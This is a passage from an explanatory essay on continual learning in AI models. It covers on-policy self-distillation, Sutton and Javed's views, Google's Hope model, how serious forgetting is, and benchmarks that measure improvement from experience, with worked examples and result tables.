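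Patel gave several reasons for rejecting it. Models get good at coding partly because a thousand copies can attempt the same task on identical software, but an election or a court case happens only once, so a model has to learn from scarce experience in the real world. A long context also takes a lot of memory. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, stores about 35 million times as much information per token (a word or part of a word) of context as its weights hold per token of training data. Finally, what a model learns in one deployment doesn't improve the model itself unless developers put the lessons into its weights.

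The argument about the resources needed to store context isn't decisive, because Patel himself mentions working techniques for compressing it. The argument from scarce experience is better, but it also counts against changing the weights, because ordinary weight updates need far more examples than in-context learning does. A person might learn a lot from a week in one office, but that week might provide too few examples to train a model.

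### Putting a session into the weights

Patel's leading candidate for getting round this was on-policy self-distillation. The method uses two versions of the same model, a teacher and a student. Only the teacher has the record of a long working session in its context. Training changes the student's weights until it behaves as though it had that record too.

The student first attempts a task. At each token of the attempt, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token. In symbols, it reduces

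L(θ) = Σ_t D( p_θ(· | x, y_<t), p_T(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here x is the task, y_<t is the student's attempt before token *t*, and c is the record of the session. p_θ and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and D measures how far apart they are. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own attempts, and "self" means the teacher is the same model as the student.

Suppose a model has spent a week in an accounts department and learned that the firm dates its invoices from delivery, not from the order. On a new invoice, the student gives "delivery" a 10% chance of being the next word and "order" 90%, while the teacher gives the reverse. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, the gap at that word is about 1.76. Where the week's experience makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities match, so the gap is zero and training has no reason to change the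 weights.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often gives one reward for a whole attempt, and somebody has to define what earns it. Self-distillation gives feedback on every token and requires no separate reward. Patel also preferred it to training the model on the transcript of the session, because people don't get better at their jobs by memorising everything that happened each day. He expected less catastrophic forgetting because the changes are small and targeted.

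The method also has weaknesses. Once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the teacher's feedback becomes less useful. Patel suggested that the teacher could rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. More fundamentally, the student can learn only what the teacher picked up from its context. Self-distillation therefore relies on the same in-context learning that Amodei was counting on, and adds a way to make the results last. Patel reported no trials of the method on a real job.

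### Sutton and Javed: learning should never stop

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, dislikes the term. "All learning is continual," he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, and he thought it strange that AI researchers needed the extra word. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

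The argument starts from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation. On this view, the agent should fit that approximation to the part of the world it is in and keep adjusting it as things change, which no amount of training before release can replace.

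They accept that context is useful but don't think it is enough. Javed gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. He wants AI systems to be able to revise something equally basic after relying on it for years.

Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, which the network would also learn, so that most weights would barely change when a new example came in. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues used against loss of plasticity. According to Javed, developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these algorithms, because they couldn't just add them to an existing one. Sutton hoped to combine these methods over the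 next couple of years. The cure is therefore still a plan for large models, and the people proposing it have a company that depends on it.

### The forecasts in late 2026

With a few weeks of 2026 left, whether Douglas was right depends largely on what counts as "satisfying". Javed already counted the autocomplete model in Cursor, a code editor, as an example of continual learning, because its weights change in response to users' behaviour. Patel's standard is much higher. In August, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still wrote about what would change "once we have continual learning", and still thought that leaving themselves notes between sessions couldn't enable AIs to do whole jobs as well as people.

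Amodei's forecasts have later deadlines. In early 2026 he thought there was a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two. He also had a hunch, which he put at about 50%, that within one to three years an AI would edit video for Patel as well as a person who had been in the job for six months. He was at least 95% confident that this would happen within ten years.

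Some researchers still take the obstacle seriously. In September Patel asked three of them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might have failed to generalise beyond their training while continual learning proved extremely hard, though he thought this unlikely.

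The forecasters who expect automated research to speed everything up have moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, went much further. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

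They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would have to handle work that takes people months to learn, so their forecast implies roughly even odds that Patel's gap will no longer matter in practice about four years before his 2032 date. The forecast could come true even if the AI's weights stayed frozen and it relied on a long context and good notes.

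## Would solving forgetting give an AI that learns on the job?

Solving forgetting would not be enough to give an AI that learns on the job, because an AI could keep every ability and still gain nothing from a year of work. People use "continual learning" for weights that change while a system is in use, for old abilities that survive new training, and for performance that improves with experience. A system can have one of these without the others.

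Three hypothetical AI editors each do ten jobs for the same podcast. At the start, the podcast accepts 50% of their drafts, and a magazine that also uses them accepts 70%. The first editor has frozen weights and keeps no notes. The second has the same frozen weights but writes down what the producer likes and rereads these notes before each job. The third keeps no notes, but its developer retrains it after every job.

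| Editor | Do its weights change? | Podcast drafts accepted, first job to tenth | Magazine drafts accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 50% to 50% | 70% to 70% |
| Note-keeping | No | 50% to 80% | 70% to 70% |
| Retrained | Yes | 50% to 80% | 70% to 40% |

The frozen editor doesn't forget anything, but it doesn't learn anything either. On a test of forgetting, such as backward transfer, it would score as high as the note-keeping editor, and the retrained editor would come last. The podcast's producer, who never sees the magazine's drafts, would rate the retrained and note-keeping editors equally and find the frozen one of little use. Eliminating forgetting would restore the 30 points the retrained editor lost at the magazine, but it would not improve the frozen editor.

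*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts continual learning into three levels by where a system keeps what it learns. The levels are in-context learning, storage-based learning, which uses external memory, and parameter-based learning, which changes the weights after release. The note-keeping editor is at the second level and the retrained editor at the third, yet they do equally well for the podcast, so a higher level doesn't imply a better learner. The paper lists catastrophic forgetting as one of several possible failures, along with the erosion of safety training. Pacchiardi and colleagues worry that developers test a system at release, although learning at any level can change its behaviour afterwards.

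### Systems whose weights do change

Google's Nested Learning research, published in November 2025, is a much-discussed attempt at the third level. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the researchers see an ordinary language model as learning at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, adapts instantly but only to the current context, and its weights do not change at all.

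Hope, the researchers' model, adds update speeds in between. It has a chain of blocks, and each block keeps its weights fixed for a stretch of text, then updates them once. Blocks that update often take in new information quickly, while those that update rarely help preserve earlier information.

The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. The researchers also adapted an 8-billion-weight version of Llama, an openly available model, by replacing some of its frozen parts with these blocks and training it further. They then taught it to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its ability in the first language when it started learning the second. With three levels of blocks, it did nearly as well as a model that learned only one language. The adapted model also outperformed in-context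 learning and several other methods at learning new categories in sequence.

Bing Liu, who co-wrote the 2018 book on lifelong learning, told Transformer that Google's work on Hope was not a breakthrough and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said that to learn at a human level, a system would need to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting the old. Google mostly tested the last of these, and did not check whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings.

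Liu's objection seems right about what Hope adds. The model learned something of two new languages, but ordinary in-context learning could already learn one, so the improvement was in retaining the first language after learning the second. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, also doubted that his results were enough to solve continual learning. Cost is another obstacle, because companies save money by serving many users from one copy of the weights, while almost all of Hope's weights can change separately in each session.

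By contrast, Cursor's Tab, the autocomplete model that Javed counted as an example of continual learning, already learns from its users. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2026 that it learns to predict which suggested edits programmers will accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. All of those requests train it on the same objective. It can learn what programmers in general tend to accept, but it doesn't learn separate weights for each company.

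Patel knew of no model that did this, which he attributed to the scarcity of data in any one session. So although Tab's weights change in use and it can improve at autocomplete, it does not become anything like an employee who has spent six months learning how one organisation works.

### How serious is forgetting now?

Lampinen thinks continual-learning researchers focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. He points out that developers train language models in stages with very different data: first huge amounts of general text, later examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning. This wouldn't work if each stage erased much of what the model had learned in the previous one.

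He attributes much of the improvement to network size. Older experiments often used networks with only a few layers. He reports that in wider networks, the weight changes for different tasks overlap and conflict less. Networks that have trained on a broad range of data also forget less than networks starting from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. He adds that a network's inner layers often retain information about an old task after the network's score on it has dropped, so retraining just the output layers can recover much of the ability. That fits the much older result from Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose network relearned its sums unusually fast.

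Transformer, on the other hand, reported some evidence that larger language models forget more. The two claims could both be true, depending on how forgetting is measured. If a small model falls from 40% to 35% on an old task and a large one falls from 80% to 70%, the large model has lost twice as many points, but both have lost an eighth of their original score, and the large one still scores twice as high. The amount of forgetting also depends on what the model learns next and whether the developer mixes in old data, so a general trend with size, in either direction, wouldn't be enough to predict how much a particular model would forget on a particular job.

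Lampinen's argument from the training stages is good evidence that developers can keep forgetting under control when they choose the data. They can add a stage to smooth the transition between two others, and they often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The data would be much less carefully chosen for a model learning from whatever happened at one podcast last week, so success in the developer's training runs doesn't guarantee success on the job.

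He finds current models weakest at cumulative learning, the kind of helpful transfer between tasks that Ring and Thrun sought in the 1990s. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't always learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as one might hope after so much training. They often learn a new task well in context, but there is no general method for using what they learned in later tasks.

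Lampinen allows that existing techniques might be enough in combination. A model could write notes, retrieve them when relevant, and later distil them into its weights. Like Amodei, he cautions that AI may not need continual learning to reach any particular goal.

Research on forgetting is still relevant to learning on the job when the learning goes into the weights. Patel himself said that an AI that learns a job this way shouldn't overwrite the other things it knows, which was part of the appeal of on-policy self-distillation. For example, a company that serves both the podcast and the magazine couldn't use the retrained editor.

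Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an existing remedy that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the main model frozen. The company could train one set for each client, so that learning about the podcast couldn't damage the work for the magazine. But like Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate networks, the sets wouldn't share what they learned. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

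### Measuring improvement from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether AI gets better with experience. It uses six tasks, each a sequence of related problems that share some hidden structure. In one task, the AI answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are deliberately obscure, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The AI can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of them it doesn't use. If it remembers how the prices work, it doesn't need to use queries to find out again. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the AI has learned becomes wrong.

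A strong model could score well on such a task without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once with a reset before every problem. The gain on problem *t* is

g_t = r_t(with experience) − r_t(after reset)

where r_t is the reward on that problem. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

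normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward after reset) / (maximum reward − average reward after reset)

If the two successful editors improve by equal steps from 50% to 80%, they average 65% over the ten jobs. Their normalised gain is (65 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 30%, while the frozen editor's is zero. The retrained editor's losses at the magazine would go unnoticed unless the sequence included some of the magazine's work.

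These are some of the results from the real benchmark:

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
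| Notepad that the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

The top few systems are too close to rank with confidence, but specialised memory had no clear advantage over leaving everything in the context. ACE cost about twice as much as the best system and achieved a third of the gain. The best system gained most in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, and very little in poker, fixing software or estimating patient survival.

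Some of the failures look like forgetting, even though no weights changed. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes an agent that concluded its sales forecast was too high, lowered it, decided the new one was too low, and went back to the original instead of trying something in between. Another agent had relevant notes from earlier medical studies but wrongly dismissed them as belonging to a different kind of study.

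Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain in two. The gain on the first problem after the environment changes measures how well old knowledge carries over, and the gain on the problems that follow measures how well the system adapts to new feedback. GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad gained the most on that problem but adapted less well to new feedback. So even with frozen weights, an agent can have trouble keeping old knowledge while taking in new.

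The benchmark's sequences are short, from 12 to 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues tested no systems that change their weights. The formula behind the 25.4% uses the highest possible reward as its maximum, not a human score, so the figure doesn't mean that the systems learned a quarter of what a person would. On 25 November 2026 the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, whose models date from April or earlier.

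How much an agent gains also depends on whether its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier tasks would be useful later. The tasks covered coding, research and language reasoning. The designed sequences distinguished good memory systems from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely did so. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. This is close to Thrun's old condition that the tasks must be suitably related, so a gain of zero may reflect the choice of tasks as much as the agent.

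A single score at the end of a long sequence also may not show whether an agent never learned something or learned it and then lost it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing an ability before the agent has had the relevant experience, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled change to its memory. Comparing the results can show which happened.

Other tests are more favourable to external memory. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays, using two kinds of agent software. For every model, every setup with memory scored higher than the same software without it. But adding a specialised memory system to the software's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

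The newest models also seem better at learning from practice. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure, mostly card-based board game ten times, and only the last two games count. Epoch AI compares the better of those two with the better of two games played without practice in a separate run. In July 2026, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

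The models could carry lessons forward only through notes and summaries of their context. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure. Playing one board game is very different from doing a job, but the models did improve through practice while their weights stayed frozen, and the improvement appeared within about three months.

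### Does the term include learning from little data?

In an online argument about AGI timelines, one participant gave several reasons for thinking AGI was not near, including that AI needs too much data and generalises poorly. Another replied that most of these came down to a lack of continual learning, which they understood as adapting to a changing situation from very little data. The first participant cited a definition from IBM, training a model on new tasks in sequence while preserving the old ones, and accused the other of confusing the term with something much broader. The first argued that a system could meet IBM's definition and still use data as inefficiently as current AI does.

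The first participant was right under the research sense of the term, which sets no limit on how many examples a network may need. But the second had a good case under the forecasting sense, because an AI editor has to learn from one client's feedback, and there may not be much of it. Asking a researcher for the correct definition would not have settled the matter. Asawa defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons", which includes both the retention the first participant wanted and the data efficiency the second wanted.
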